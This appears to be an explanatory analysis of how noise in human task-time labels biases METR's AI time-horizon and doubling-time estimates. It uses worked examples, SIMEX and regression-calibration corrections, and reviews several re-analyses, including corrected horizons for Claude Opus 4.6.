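It is 1 if the labels are exact and approaches 0 as noise swamps the real differences. With classical error, λ also gives the amount of attenuation, which is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose that a model's pass rate y falls steadily with the true log length:

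y = a − s·x

An analyst who has only the labels fits a line of y against w. The least-squares slope is the covariance of y and w (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of w. The noise has nothing to do with y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

covariance of y and w = −sτ²

variance of w = τ² + σ²

fitted slope = −sτ²/(τ² + σ²) = −λs

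Carroll and Ruppert illustrate this with 50 simulated points whose true slope is 1 and whose noise is as large as the true spread. Here λ is 0.5, so the fitted line should be about half as steep as the true one. λ does not depend on the number of points, so adding equally noisy tasks does not correct the slope.

If the noise averages zero, the average label still equals the average true log length, μ. The fitted line still gives the correct pass rate at μ, so the noise tilts the line around that point. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks at the average length and loses 10 percentage points for each unit of log length. Its true pass rate reaches 50% two units above the average. If λ is 0.8, the fitted line loses only 8 points per unit and reaches 50% at 2.5 units, which is 1/λ times as far from the average.

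### From the line to the success curve

The same thing happens to the 50% point of a success curve if the true log lengths and the noise both follow bell curves. Consider all the tasks that have the same label, w. Their true log lengths also follow a bell curve, with

average = μ + λ(w − μ)

variance = λσ²

The average lies closer to μ than the label does, because extreme labels are partly the result of noise. The model's pass rate on this group is its true success curve averaged over the group's true lengths. On a log scale the success curve is symmetric about its 50% point, and so is the bell curve about its centre. The group's pass rate is therefore exactly 50% when the average true log length equals log h, the log of the model's true horizon. Setting μ + λ(w − μ) equal to log h and solving for w gives the horizon that an analyst would read from the labels, h′:

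log h′ − μ = (log h − μ)/λ

If m is the suite's average length (the geometric mean, e^μ), the formula becomes

h′/m = (h/m)^(1/λ)

If a model's horizon equals the suite's average task length, the measured horizon is correct, at least at the 50% point. The measured horizon is too long for models above the average and too short for models below it, and the error grows with distance from the average.

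The slope of the curve needs an approximation. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, there is no exact formula for the bias in logistic regression, the statistical method that fits curves of this shape. The slope shrinks by roughly λ if the noise is small or the effect of the variable is small to moderate. For a success curve, a closer approximation is

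β′ ≈ λβ/√(1 + 0.35β²λσ²)

The square root represents a second source of flattening. Tasks with the same label still differ in true length, and averaging a curve over a range of lengths flattens it. METR explains why this shortens 80% horizons. If a task with a short label is actually long, a model that should have passed will probably fail, which lowers the pass rate a lot. If the task is even shorter than its label, the model would have passed anyway, so the pass rate hardly rises.

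### The invented suite

Take an imaginary suite whose average task length is 30 minutes, with τ = 2.0 and σ = 0.8 in natural logs. About 95% of the tasks truly take between 36 seconds and 25 hours. The noise is about the same size as METR found for a single timed attempt. The reliability ratio is

λ = 4/(4 + 0.64) = 0.86

and 1/λ is 1.16. Every model in the example has a true slope of β = 1.

If a model's true horizon is four hours, that is eight times the average task length. The horizon measured from the labels is 8^1.16, or 11.2, times the average, which is about 5.6 hours, because tasks labeled 5.6 hours typically take four hours. If a model's true horizon is four minutes, the average is 7.5 times as long. The horizon measured from the labels is 2.9 minutes, and the average is 10.4 times as long as that.

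The noise also reduces the slope from 1 to about 0.79. With a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but with the flatter slope it comes out at about a sixth. The table shows both effects:

| True 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
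| 4 hours | 5.6 hours | 60 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 16 hours | 28 hours | 4 hours | 4.8 hours |

These figures are approximate because a logistic curve averaged over noisy lengths is not exactly logistic, but in this example the approximation changes the predicted pass rates by less than a percentage point.

The model at the average length has the right 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is almost a third too short. For the four-hour model, the two distortions nearly cancel at 80%, because the stretching away from the average multiplies its horizons by 1.4 and the flatter slope cuts its 80% horizon by a similar factor. They cancel exactly for a model with a true horizon of about five hours. The 80% horizon is too long for stronger models and too short for weaker ones, so an 80% horizon that looks right for one model isn't evidence that the labels are accurate.

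Suppose the four-minute model came out 24 months before the four-hour model. The true horizon grew by a factor of 60, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. The measured horizon grew from 2.9 to 335 minutes, a factor of 115, which is 6.9 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. The noise makes progress look about 16% faster.

The 80% horizons lead to the same wrong answer, since their measured values also grow by a factor of 115. In general, when all the models have the same slope and researchers test them on the same suite, the measured doubling time is λ times the true one. The noise multiplies the weakest model's horizon by 0.7 and the 16-hour model's by 1.7, whereas a level shift would multiply every horizon by the same factor. A forecaster would have trouble spotting the problem on a chart of horizons against release dates, because a trend that is truly straight stays straight and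 only becomes steeper.

The result is sensitive to how many people tried each task. If every label came from four successful attempts, σ would be about 0.4 and the four-hour model would come out at 4.3 hours. If every label were a researcher's estimate with classical noise of about 1.05, the same model would come out at 7.1 hours.

### Why a narrow range of lengths is worse

The formula for λ compares noise with the true spread of lengths, so the same noise does more damage in a suite whose tasks are closer together. The next table keeps the average length at 30 minutes and σ at 0.8, and changes only τ:

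| τ | Middle 95% of true lengths | λ | Measured horizon of the 4-hour model | Measured doubling time (truly 4.1 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13 seconds to 67 hours | 0.91 | 4.9 hours | 3.7 months |
| 2.0 | 36 seconds to 25 hours | 0.86 | 5.6 hours | 3.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.6 minutes to 9.5 hours | 0.78 | 7.2 hours | 3.2 months |
| 1.0 | 4 minutes to 3.6 hours | 0.61 | 15 hours | 2.5 months |

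A label that is wrong by a factor of two barely changes a task's position in a suite whose tasks take anywhere from seconds to days, but it can move a task from the middle to near the top if nearly all the tasks take between four minutes and four hours. In the last row, the measured horizon is also longer than almost any label in the suite, so it comes from extending the flattened curve past the data.

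A researcher might want to drop one-second and one-minute tasks because they reveal little about strong models. Removing them narrows the range of task lengths and raises the average. With a narrower range, the noise distorts the curve more, but the higher average brings strong models closer to the point around which the curve tilts. If the average length rose from 30 minutes to an hour and nothing else changed, the four-hour model would be estimated at 5.0 hours instead of 5.6. Dropping the short tasks could make a particular model's estimate more or less accurate, depending on which effect is larger.

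Carroll and Ruppert warn against borrowing a reliability ratio from another study for the same reason. Their example is a questionnaire that measured what share of people's calories came from fat, in a study of nurses around Boston and in a national sample by the American Cancer Society. The variance of the differences between measurements was nearly the same in both groups, 47 and 45, so the questionnaire was about equally noisy. But the variance of the sums was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample, whose diets varied more. If these figures come from two measurements per person,

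λ = (variance of sums − variance of differences)/(variance of sums + variance of differences)

which gives 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample. A forecaster who worked out λ for one version of a task suite would likewise need to work it out again after adding tasks, even if the new labels were exactly as noisy as the old ones.

Every label in the invented suite has the same noise, which makes it simpler than a real suite. METR's shortest tasks have several careful timings each, while many of its longest have only an estimate. Noise concentrated in the long tasks would barely change the measured horizons of weak models and would mostly distort those of the strongest, so a straight trend could appear to bend upwards near its end.

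### Shrinking the labels

If the analyst knows λ, the formula for the measured horizon also works in reverse:

log h = μ + λ(log h′ − μ)

For the four-hour model, this turns 5.6 hours back into four. The analyst can also apply the correction to the labels before fitting the curve, by replacing each label with the average true log length of tasks with that label, μ + λ(w − μ). In the invented suite, a label of eight hours becomes 5.5 hours and a label of two minutes becomes just under three minutes. Statisticians call this regression calibration, and Carroll and Ruppert report that it works extremely well for logistic curves when the true values follow a bell curve.

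The correction increases the random error of the estimate. In Carroll and Ruppert's example, a study of saturated fat and breast cancer, more than three-quarters of the variance in recorded fat intake seemed to be noise. Correcting for this changed the fitted coefficient from −0.97 to −4.67, but the corrected coefficient's 95% interval ran from −10.37 to −1.38. With λ at 0.86, random error would increase far less. In a narrow suite with many estimated labels, a corrected horizon could be close to right on average and still too uncertain to use.

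The correction also needs a value of σ from another source, because an analyst can't tell from the labels and the models' results alone whether a shallow curve comes from noisy labels or from a model whose success really does fall slowly with length. Repeated baselines of the same task can provide σ, but for tasks with only an estimated time, the analyst has to assume that the noise is similar to that of other tasks.

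### Berkson error leaves the 50% point in place

Tasks with the same calibrated label still differ in true length, but the true log lengths of tasks labeled w now average w, rather than a value closer to the middle of the suite. The remaining error is therefore Berkson error, and the pass rate reaches 50% at the model's true horizon.

A result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) covers both kinds of error at once. To study whether an AI agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, Zhao compared two curves for the same AI model. The first, S(x), is the chance that a single run passes, and the second is the chance that two runs of the same task both pass. In Zhao's model, the second curve is the first shifted by θ along the log scale, or S(x + θ). Zhao uses θ to infer how the risk of failure changes, and noisy labels could distort θ.

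The lemma (a minor result that a proof uses as a step) assumes that the true log length of a task labeled w is

x = a + bw + u

where b is positive and u is noise unrelated to the label. The observed height of each curve at w is an average over u. Write A(w) for the observed single-run curve, which is the average of S(a + bw + u). The observed curve for two passes is then

average of S(a + bw + u + θ) = average of S(a + b(w + θ/b) + u) = A(w + θ/b)

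The distance between the curves changes from θ to θ/b. With classical error and normal distributions, b equals λ, so the distance grows by a factor of 1/λ. With Berkson error, b is 1, so the distance does not change.

Zhao states the lemma for these two curves, but the same algebra applies to the success curves of any two models with the same slope. Their curves are also copies of each other, shifted by the log of the ratio of their horizons, which gives the result for the doubling time directly. Classical error divides this log ratio by λ, turning a factor of 60 into a factor of 115 in the invented suite, while Berkson error leaves the factor at 60. If the noise is symmetric, the position of a single model's 50% point also follows, because the observed curve crosses 50% where a + bw equals log h. With Berkson error, a is 0 and b is 1, so the crossing is at h.

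Berkson error does flatten the curve, because each point on it averages over tasks of different lengths. Carroll and Ruppert note that for a straight line this only adds scatter and doesn't change the fitted slope. A success curve bends, so its slope falls. With σ = 0.8 and β = 1, the fitted slope is about 0.90. The model at the average length gets an 80% horizon of 6.5 minutes instead of 7.5, and the four-hour model gets 52 minutes instead of 60. Both horizons are too short by the same 14%, so the doubling time is still correct.

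Zhao also calculated the effect of classical error using the noise levels METR measured. The shift grew by 5.8% with the noise of a single timed attempt and by 10.9% with the noise of a researcher's estimate. Both increases are smaller than the 16% in the invented suite because Zhao's example has a wider range of task lengths. They correspond to a τ of about 3.2 under the formula for λ.

The kind of error in METR's labels is clear for some tasks and uncertain for others. Timed attempts are direct, repeatable measurements, so their noise is mostly classical. The noise in a researcher's estimate could be classical or Berkson. If the researcher judges each task separately, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the noise is classical. If the researcher knows from experience that most tasks are of medium length and adjusts extreme first impressions toward the middle, the estimates are already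 calibrated and the noise is closer to Berkson. METR measured the spread of estimates around the true lengths, but that spread can be the same in both cases.

Fitting a line of log baseline times against log estimates, for the tasks that have both an estimate and later baselines, could separate the two cases. The slope of that line is Zhao's b. It is 1 if tasks typically take as long as estimated, whether the estimate is ten minutes or ten hours, and below 1 if the baselines fall closer to the middle at both ends. METR expects most of its longest labels to be too long, which amounts to expecting a slope below 1. In the invented suite, the two cases give doubling times of 3.5 and 4.1 months.

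## METR's attempt to remove label noise from its estimates

The true task lengths are known in the invented suite but not in METR's, so METR has to estimate how much noisy labels have shifted its results. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation, tried two methods in METR's March 2026 note. Both matter most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon depends heavily on a few long labels.

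### Capping every label at eight hours

Barry first lowered every label above eight hours to eight and refitted the curves. He sees good reasons to believe that several tasks really take eight hours or more, so this assumption is pessimistic. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. Older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less.

Lowering labels would shorten the horizons even if every label were correct, so the fall is not evidence of noise. But the fall would have been much larger if a handful of greatly exaggerated labels had produced the long horizons. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, meaning their fitted curves give them a better than even chance on the tasks at the cap. The same 10% to 15% fall would put the horizon of Opus 4.6 between 10 and 11 hours.

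The cap changes at most 26 of the 228 labels, because only 31 tasks have labels of eight hours or more and the five RE-Bench problems are already at eight. Barry points out that a two-hour task labeled six hours would keep its label. In the invented suite, tasks labeled six hours typically take 4.3 hours and tasks labeled 20 hours typically take 12, so an eight-hour cap would leave the six-hour labels too long and make the 20-hour labels too short. The 10% to 15% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of noise.

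### Adding noise to find out what noise does

The other method, SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), makes the labels noisier on purpose. If the horizon grows with the noise, an analyst can follow the trend back to estimate the horizon without noise. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), the statisticians Cook and Stefanski introduced SIMEX in 1994 for straight-line fits with classical error of known size in a single variable.

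Suppose the noise already in the labels has a variance of σ². The analyst adds fresh noise with a variance of λσ², which brings the total to

(1 + λ)σ²

In SIMEX, λ is the noise multiplier, not the reliability ratio, which statisticians often write with the same letter. At λ = 0 the labels are unchanged, at λ = 1 the noise variance doubles, and at λ = −1 it is zero. Nobody can add a negative amount of noise, so the analyst has to extrapolate to λ = −1 from the estimates at 0 and above.

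Barry used the noise levels he had already measured. On the natural-log scale, he added noise with a variance of 0.78²/n to labels based on n successful attempts and 1.05² to researchers' estimates. He added none to the few-second SWAA tasks, because METR timed them differently and they barely affect the horizons of interest.

Most of the added noise therefore goes into the labels of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks in the whole suite as having lengths estimated by an expert, but METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With λ at 1, a 16-hour label would fall between 4 and 61 hours in 80% of the noisier datasets if it was an estimate, and between 10 and 26 hours if it was based on four successful attempts.

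For each value of λ, Barry made 200 noisier copies of the labels and refitted the success curve to every copy. The usual practice, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes it, is 100 copies at each of four levels, with λ running from 0.5 to 2. He then fitted an exponential curve to the results:

horizon at λ ÷ original horizon = e^(cλ)

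The constant c says how fast the horizon grows with noise. Setting λ to −1 gives the corrected value:

corrected horizon = original horizon × e^(−c)

For Opus 4.6 the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that c is about 0.45. Each unit of λ then multiplies the horizon by 1.57. Doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon from 12 hours to about 19, and removing the noise shortens the 12-hour horizon by the same factor.

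The exponential shape is exactly right for the invented suite. There, the measured horizon h′ depends on λ as

log h′ − μ = (log h − μ)(1 + (1 + λ)σ²/τ²)

so the log of the measured horizon rises by the same amount for each unit of λ. For the model with a true horizon of four hours, the values are:

| λ | Horizon read from the labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 hours |
| 1 | 7.8 hours |
| 0 | 5.6 hours |
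| −1 | 4.0 hours |

An exponential fitted to the first three rows recovers the true four hours. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) describes a quadratic as the usual choice in SIMEX, and a quadratic through the same three values gives 4.2 hours. A straight line gives 2.8 hours. All three curves pass close to the simulated values, but their noise-free estimates span more than an hour.

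The noise in METR's suite varies from task to task, and its labels stop at 30 hours, so nobody can derive the right extrapolation curve for it. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* notes that SIMEX depends on choosing the correct curve, which is known for simple straight-line fits but has to be guessed in most other settings. *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* (2026) found that the quadratic curve extrapolated poorly in the problem it studied.

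### The corrected horizons of Opus 4.6

Barry repeated the correction with several kinds of success curve. Two need a word of explanation. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failing a task as a death. LOESS assumes no overall shape, and at each task length it fits a short straight line to the nearest half of the tasks. The uncorrected horizons in this table, apart from the standard curve's, follow from Barry's corrected figures and percentages:

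| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |
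| LOESS | – | No result | 1 h 23 min (+23%) |

Correcting the standard curve lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon, so the curve becomes steeper, with β rising from about 0.6 to about 0.8. Label noise also flattened the curve in the worked example, but there the 80% horizon of such a strong model would have been too long, whereas in METR's data it was too short. The flattening seems to be stronger in METR's data, perhaps because the noise is concentrated in the few long tasks that determine the right-hand side of the curve.

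The corrected horizons agree much better than the uncorrected ones. The longest 50% horizon was 1.4 times the shortest before the correction and 1.15 times afterwards, when all four lay within about an hour of each other. This is some reason to think that part of the disagreement between curves came from their different responses to noisy labels. But Barry gave every curve the same assumed noise and the same exponential extrapolation, so a mistake in either would move all the results together.

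The curve with a shared slope needed the smallest correction, which Barry interprets as noise affecting it much less. In the invented suite, though, it would need the same correction as the standard curve, because every model there has the same slope. The correction may instead be small because the noisier fits kept the slope from the original data. The 50% and 80% horizons both fell by 6%, and on the private tasks both fell by 3%, which happens only if the slope hardly changes as the noise grows. But extra noise should flatten a shared slope too. If the fits did keep the original slope, the 6% correction omits any flattening the existing noise had already caused, and the true correction would be larger.

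The shared slope did best in METR's tests of predictive accuracy, but those tests use the labels of the left-out tasks, which are as noisy as the rest. Many tasks labeled eight hours are really shorter, so a flattened curve best predicts whether a model passes them. A curve can predict well from noisy labels and still give the wrong horizon in true hours. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison has the same limit, because they assume that the human times are well measured.

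Barry also ran the correction on the private tasks alone, where the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already down to 7 hours 11 minutes. With the correction, the standard curve gave 5 hours 20 minutes, and the four curves that produced a result ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Dropping the public tasks and correcting for noise were both reasonable decisions, and together they cut the headline figure by 55%, to the bottom of METR's published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours.

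The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, though it raised the 80% horizons of models of all strengths. Results from the invented suite would imply a visible change at the 50% level for a model such as GPT-5, whose horizon is well above the average task length. But METR's task lengths are more spread out than the invented ones, and models from 2025 have plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons. Label noise therefore raises the latest 50% horizons on the trend and leaves the earlier ones about where they were, rather than shifting them all by the same amount.

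### What the correction takes for granted

SIMEX cannot measure the noise already in the labels. The analyst has to supply it, and *Does Timing Matter?* names this as one of the method's main limits. The effect of a wrong guess is easy to work out from the exponential curve. If the true noise variance is k times the assumed one, the noise runs out at λ = −k instead of −1. For Opus 4.6 and the standard curve, that gives:

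| True noise variance, relative to METR's assumption | Corrected 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Half | 9.6 hours |
| Equal | 7.6 hours |
| One and a half times | 6.1 hours |

An error of that size is plausible for the estimated tasks. In a forum discussion of Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Barry recalled hearing that only about 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the baseline times. That would mean a standard deviation of about 1.3 instead of 1.05, and a variance about 50% larger. But this was a second-hand recollection, while the figure in his note comes from a proper calculation.

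The shape of the noise is uncertain too. Barry assumed a bell curve on the log scale and judged that it fitted the repeated baselines reasonably well. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who re-analysed the public data, found that more people took extremely long or short times than a bell curve would predict. A Student-t distribution, which allows for such extremes, fitted the baselines clearly better. Korenblit also tried a larger noise level for the estimated tasks and reports that it changed little in his model. His analysis is a single forum comment, but anyone can check it against METR's published runs.

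Even with the right noise level, the effect of the errors on the horizon depends on chance. When Barry doubled the noise variance, the average horizon of Opus 4.6 rose, but the change varied widely across the 200 copies. The middle 95% ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR's real labels are like one such copy, made from the true lengths by a single set of errors. Those errors may have left the horizon unchanged, or they may have multiplied it by 2.5, in which case the true figure would be under five hours. Making 2,000 copies instead of 200 would give a more precise average but wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, since no simulation can show which errors METR made.

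LOESS failed for a related reason. Its curve has no fixed shape and doesn't have to fall as tasks get longer, so in some of the noisier datasets it never dropped to 50% within the range of the labels. Those datasets therefore had no 50% horizon under LOESS. Averaging only the rest would leave out the cases where the model looked strongest, so Barry reported no figure for LOESS. The logistic curves gave a horizon for every dataset partly because their shape guarantees that they cross 50% somewhere, even if that point is far past the longest task.

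In the same discussion of Moss's post, Barry also described a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model that he had built, which treats timed and estimated tasks separately. On the original suite, its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, and its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too. SIMEX also raises the 80% horizons but lowers the 50% horizons. Barry thought his data selection explained part of the increase over METR's horizons, and most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

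### When the labels need no correction

SIMEX assumes that the existing noise is classical. Zhao shows that the simulation would not reveal it if the noise were Berkson instead. The simulated noise is always classical because it is added to the labels, so a strong model's horizon rises with λ whichever kind of error the labels already had.

Suppose the invented suite's labels are perfectly calibrated, with a spread of 2.0, and the true log lengths scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.8. The four-hour model's estimated horizon is then correct before SIMEX adds any noise. Under SIMEX it rises to 5.6 hours at λ = 1 and 7.8 at λ = 2, or 39% per unit. With classical error it also rose by 39% per unit, from 5.6 hours to 7.8 to 10.9. An analyst would therefore apply the same correction in both cases, and here it would reduce the correct four-hour estimate to 2.9 hours.

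Zhao measured the shift between the curve for one pass and the curve for two, and calculated how much SIMEX over-corrects it. With Berkson error, SIMEX removed 5.5% too much at the noise level of a single timed attempt and 9.9% too much at the noise level of an estimate. When he applied Barry's noise model to METR's current suite, the shift fell for every frontier model, and the median fell from 0.52 to 0.43. He published no intervals for the corrected values and treated the exercise as exploratory because he could not tell a real correction from an over-correction.

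This matters for Opus 4.6 because most of the long labels are estimates. If those estimates were already calibrated, much of the 36% is an over-correction, and SIMEX cannot show whether they were.

SIMEX also corrects only random error. METR's labels leave out people who failed the tasks, and when ErnestScribbler counted them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the same increase applied to Opus 4.6 and the two corrections multiplied, its horizon would rise back to about 10 to 11 hours. They may not multiply, because the two analyses used different methods. Even so, the estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes contains a bias in the opposite direction, similar in size to the one SIMEX removed.

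### Barry's ranking of the errors

Barry considers neither the cap nor SIMEX conclusive and warns readers against relying too much on the corrected figures. He thinks accounting for noise could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, estimated with the standard curve, by 25% to 40% on average. For frontier models in general, he puts the reduction at roughly 30% but says he cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. He thinks their 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, with a plausible range from 0% to 50%.

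He feels less sure about label noise than about any other modelling question he examined, but he ranks it below the choice of tasks, which often changes a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. A 30% reduction is a factor of 1.4, so his ranking is reasonable for the typical case. But a 60% reduction, the top of his range, is a factor of 2.5 and would outweigh the choice of tasks.

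Label noise probably makes METR's central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 too high, but readers can't tell this from METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is well inside that interval, as are most of the alternatives Barry tried.

He groups the loose link between human time and difficulty for AI models with the choice of tasks. The link would stay loose even if METR timed a hundred people on every task.

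## Carrying human-time uncertainty through to the doubling time

Label noise may have inflated the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by half. Forecasters also need the doubling time, and METR has argued that noisy human times barely affect it. In the January 2026 note, Kwa mentions a sensitivity check in which METR added noise to the baselines independently for each task, and the results hardly changed.

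### Independent noise and a wide range of lengths

Kwa gives no figures for the check, but the formula from the invented suite shows roughly what to expect. There, random noise in the labels multiplied the doubling time by the reliability ratio, τ²/(τ² + σ²). METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. If tasks were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, τ would be 2.66, compared with 2.0 in the invented suite. The next table adds noise at the levels that METR (2026) measured in its March note:

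| Noise added to every label | σ | Reliability ratio | A 207-day doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four timed attempts | 0.39 | 0.98 | 203 days |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 0.92 | 191 days |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 0.87 | 179 days |

Even the last figure lies inside METR's published interval of 166 to 240 days. The labels already contain some noise, so the true doubling time is probably slightly longer than the measured one, by a few per cent if most labels come from several attempts.

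Kwa's other argument concerns errors that grow with task length. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the labels are right for the shortest tasks and drift steadily to twice the correct length for the longest, the drift adds one doubling to the 13.3, so progress looks about 7% faster than it is. A drift to four times the correct length would add two doublings, or 15%.

The shortest, one-step tasks are a possible weak point in this argument because METR timed them differently and left out the time people spent reading. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025 version) reports that without these tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 came within 11% of the main rate for 2019 to 2025. Their timing therefore seems to matter little for the long-run slope.

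Both arguments are weaker for the newest models. Kwa wrote his note before Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's later correction for noise shortened that model's horizon but hardly changed those of models before Opus 4.5. The noise correction lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 from about 4.5 months to 5.0. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6, the doubling time rises from 3.2 months to 3.9. These figures are rough because they use only the two end points and mix horizons from before and after METR corrected its fitting code.

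### An error shared by the long tasks

Neither argument covers Tom Cunningham's warning about a shared error in the long tasks, most of which have no baselines. Such errors are not independent, and they all affect the few doublings that models went through in 2025 instead of building up gradually over the whole range of lengths. Cotra cites the guessed times of long tasks as one reason why horizons for the latest models are much noisier than those from 2025.

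The horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, compared with every 196 days in METR's trend since 2019. At the slower pace, Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of 158 minutes instead of 320. A shared error in the human-time labels would explain the whole speed-up only if the labels that determine Opus 4.5's horizon were about twice the true times and those that determine Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were correct.

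A smaller error would be enough to explain why Opus 4.5 is above the trend since 2023, which has a doubling time of 131 days. At that pace, Opus 4.5 would have reached 254 minutes, so human-time labels that were 26% too long would account for the gap.

Chance could easily make the average of the 26 long estimates 26% too long, but not double the true value. If the estimates had independent errors of the size METR measured and counted equally, the standard deviation of their average would be 1.05/√26, or 0.21. The average would then be at least 26% too long about one time in eight, and almost never double the true value. An error that large would require a bias the estimators shared, such as allowing too much time for getting used to an unfamiliar project. The longest labels also tend to be overestimates, which could add to the error.

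A shared error could also make researchers underestimate how long people take on long tasks, in which case the speed-up in 2025 was greater than METR measured. Timing people on some of these tasks would help to show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### The November 2026 re-analysis

Kwa's check added noise to the human times. ErnestScribbler, in a forum post published on 29 November 2026, instead tries to account for the uncertainty already in them. ErnestScribbler lists three things that METR's standard analysis ignores: failed attempts, the uncertainty in averages based on few attempts, and the roughness of estimates for tasks nobody completed.

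ErnestScribbler carries this uncertainty through to the time horizons and then to the doubling time. In general, this kind of analysis means repeating the later steps with many plausible sets of human times and seeing how far the answers spread. The results for the horizons were:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons | Size in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider | – |
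| Take failed attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 1.2 |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change from 207 days gives 186 to 228 days, which is well inside METR's own interval.

Uncertainty in the human times widens the interval by only 14% because the variances of independent errors add. On a log scale, an interval 14% wider means a variance 1.14² = 1.30 times as large. The human times therefore add 30% to the variance from the choice of tasks and chance differences between runs, so their standard deviation is a little over half that of the other two sources combined. An interval of 2 to 8 hours around a four-hour horizon would grow to about 1.8 to 8.8 hours. Adding tasks would narrow the interval more than timing the existing ones perfectly.

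A systematic error behaves very differently. The factor of 2.3 is 0.83 on a natural-log scale, close to the spread of 0.78 that METR found between individual attempts. If everyone METR hired were slower, or faster, than the typical skilled person by about that factor, the whole trend would shift by 1.2 doublings and its slope would stay the same. But the same factor applied only to the long tasks would be more than enough to erase the speed-up between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so the post's reassuring result for the doubling time doesn't resolve Cunningham's concern.

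Failed attempts mostly affect the level too. In the worst case, the 28% increase would apply to the weakest model and the 47% increase to the strongest, widening the gap between them by a factor of 1.15, or 0.2 doublings. That would be less than 2% of the almost 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, but about 8% of the 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

This is a recent forum post, and its author says AI wrote practically all the code. The code is public, so others can check it. The main results also match what one would expect from the arithmetic, which is some reason to trust them.

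### Stronger people on harder tasks

If stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, the slope would be affected, and this is the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the people METR timed on eight-hour tasks are twice as fast as those it timed on ten-minute tasks. The eight-hour tasks are then labeled as four hours. When models progress from a ten-minute horizon to an eight-hour one, their horizon doubles 5.6 times, but the measured growth is only 4.6 doublings. A measured doubling time of 207 days should then be 170. This 18% change is about twice the largest in any of the post's variations, and it is in the opposite direction from the effect of random label noise.

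Someone who knew which person had made each attempt could look for this bias by fitting

log(time) = task effect + person effect + luck

The person effect measures how fast each baseliner is across all the tasks they attempted. If fast people cluster on the long tasks, the analyst can adjust the time labels for those tasks upwards. The method needs enough people who did both short and long tasks, because otherwise the analyst can't tell a fast group from an easy set of tasks. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to run a test, but even with the data, the test could not cover tasks whose human times were only estimated.

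### Accurate times that predict difficulty badly

Better timing would remove all these errors, but it would not make human time a good guide to difficulty for AI. The same person may need 20 minutes to collect figures from several web pages and 20 minutes to find a subtle bug. Even if both labels are exact, an AI system could pass one task on every run and always fail the other.

Nguyen and Fithian separate the two quantities by giving each task a latent difficulty, which is a number that they infer from how the 26 AI systems did on it. They compare four descriptions of the log-odds that an AI system passes a task. Here α is the system's ability, t is the human time, and f is a flexible curve that can bend but never falls:

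| Description | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | α − β log₂ t, with a separate β for each system |
| Shared slope | α − β log₂ t, with one β for all systems |
| Model 1 | α − β f(log₂ t) |
| Model 2 | α − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect |

In Model 2, θ is the latent difficulty. The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time. The family effect makes a group of similar tasks easier or harder than expected for their length, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both effects average zero, and their spread can change with task length. The model also allows for the strong agreement between repeated runs.

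The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties from the current curve and the results, refits the curve to those difficulties, and repeats. To get a time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average the chance of success over all the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have, then find the length at which that average is 50%.

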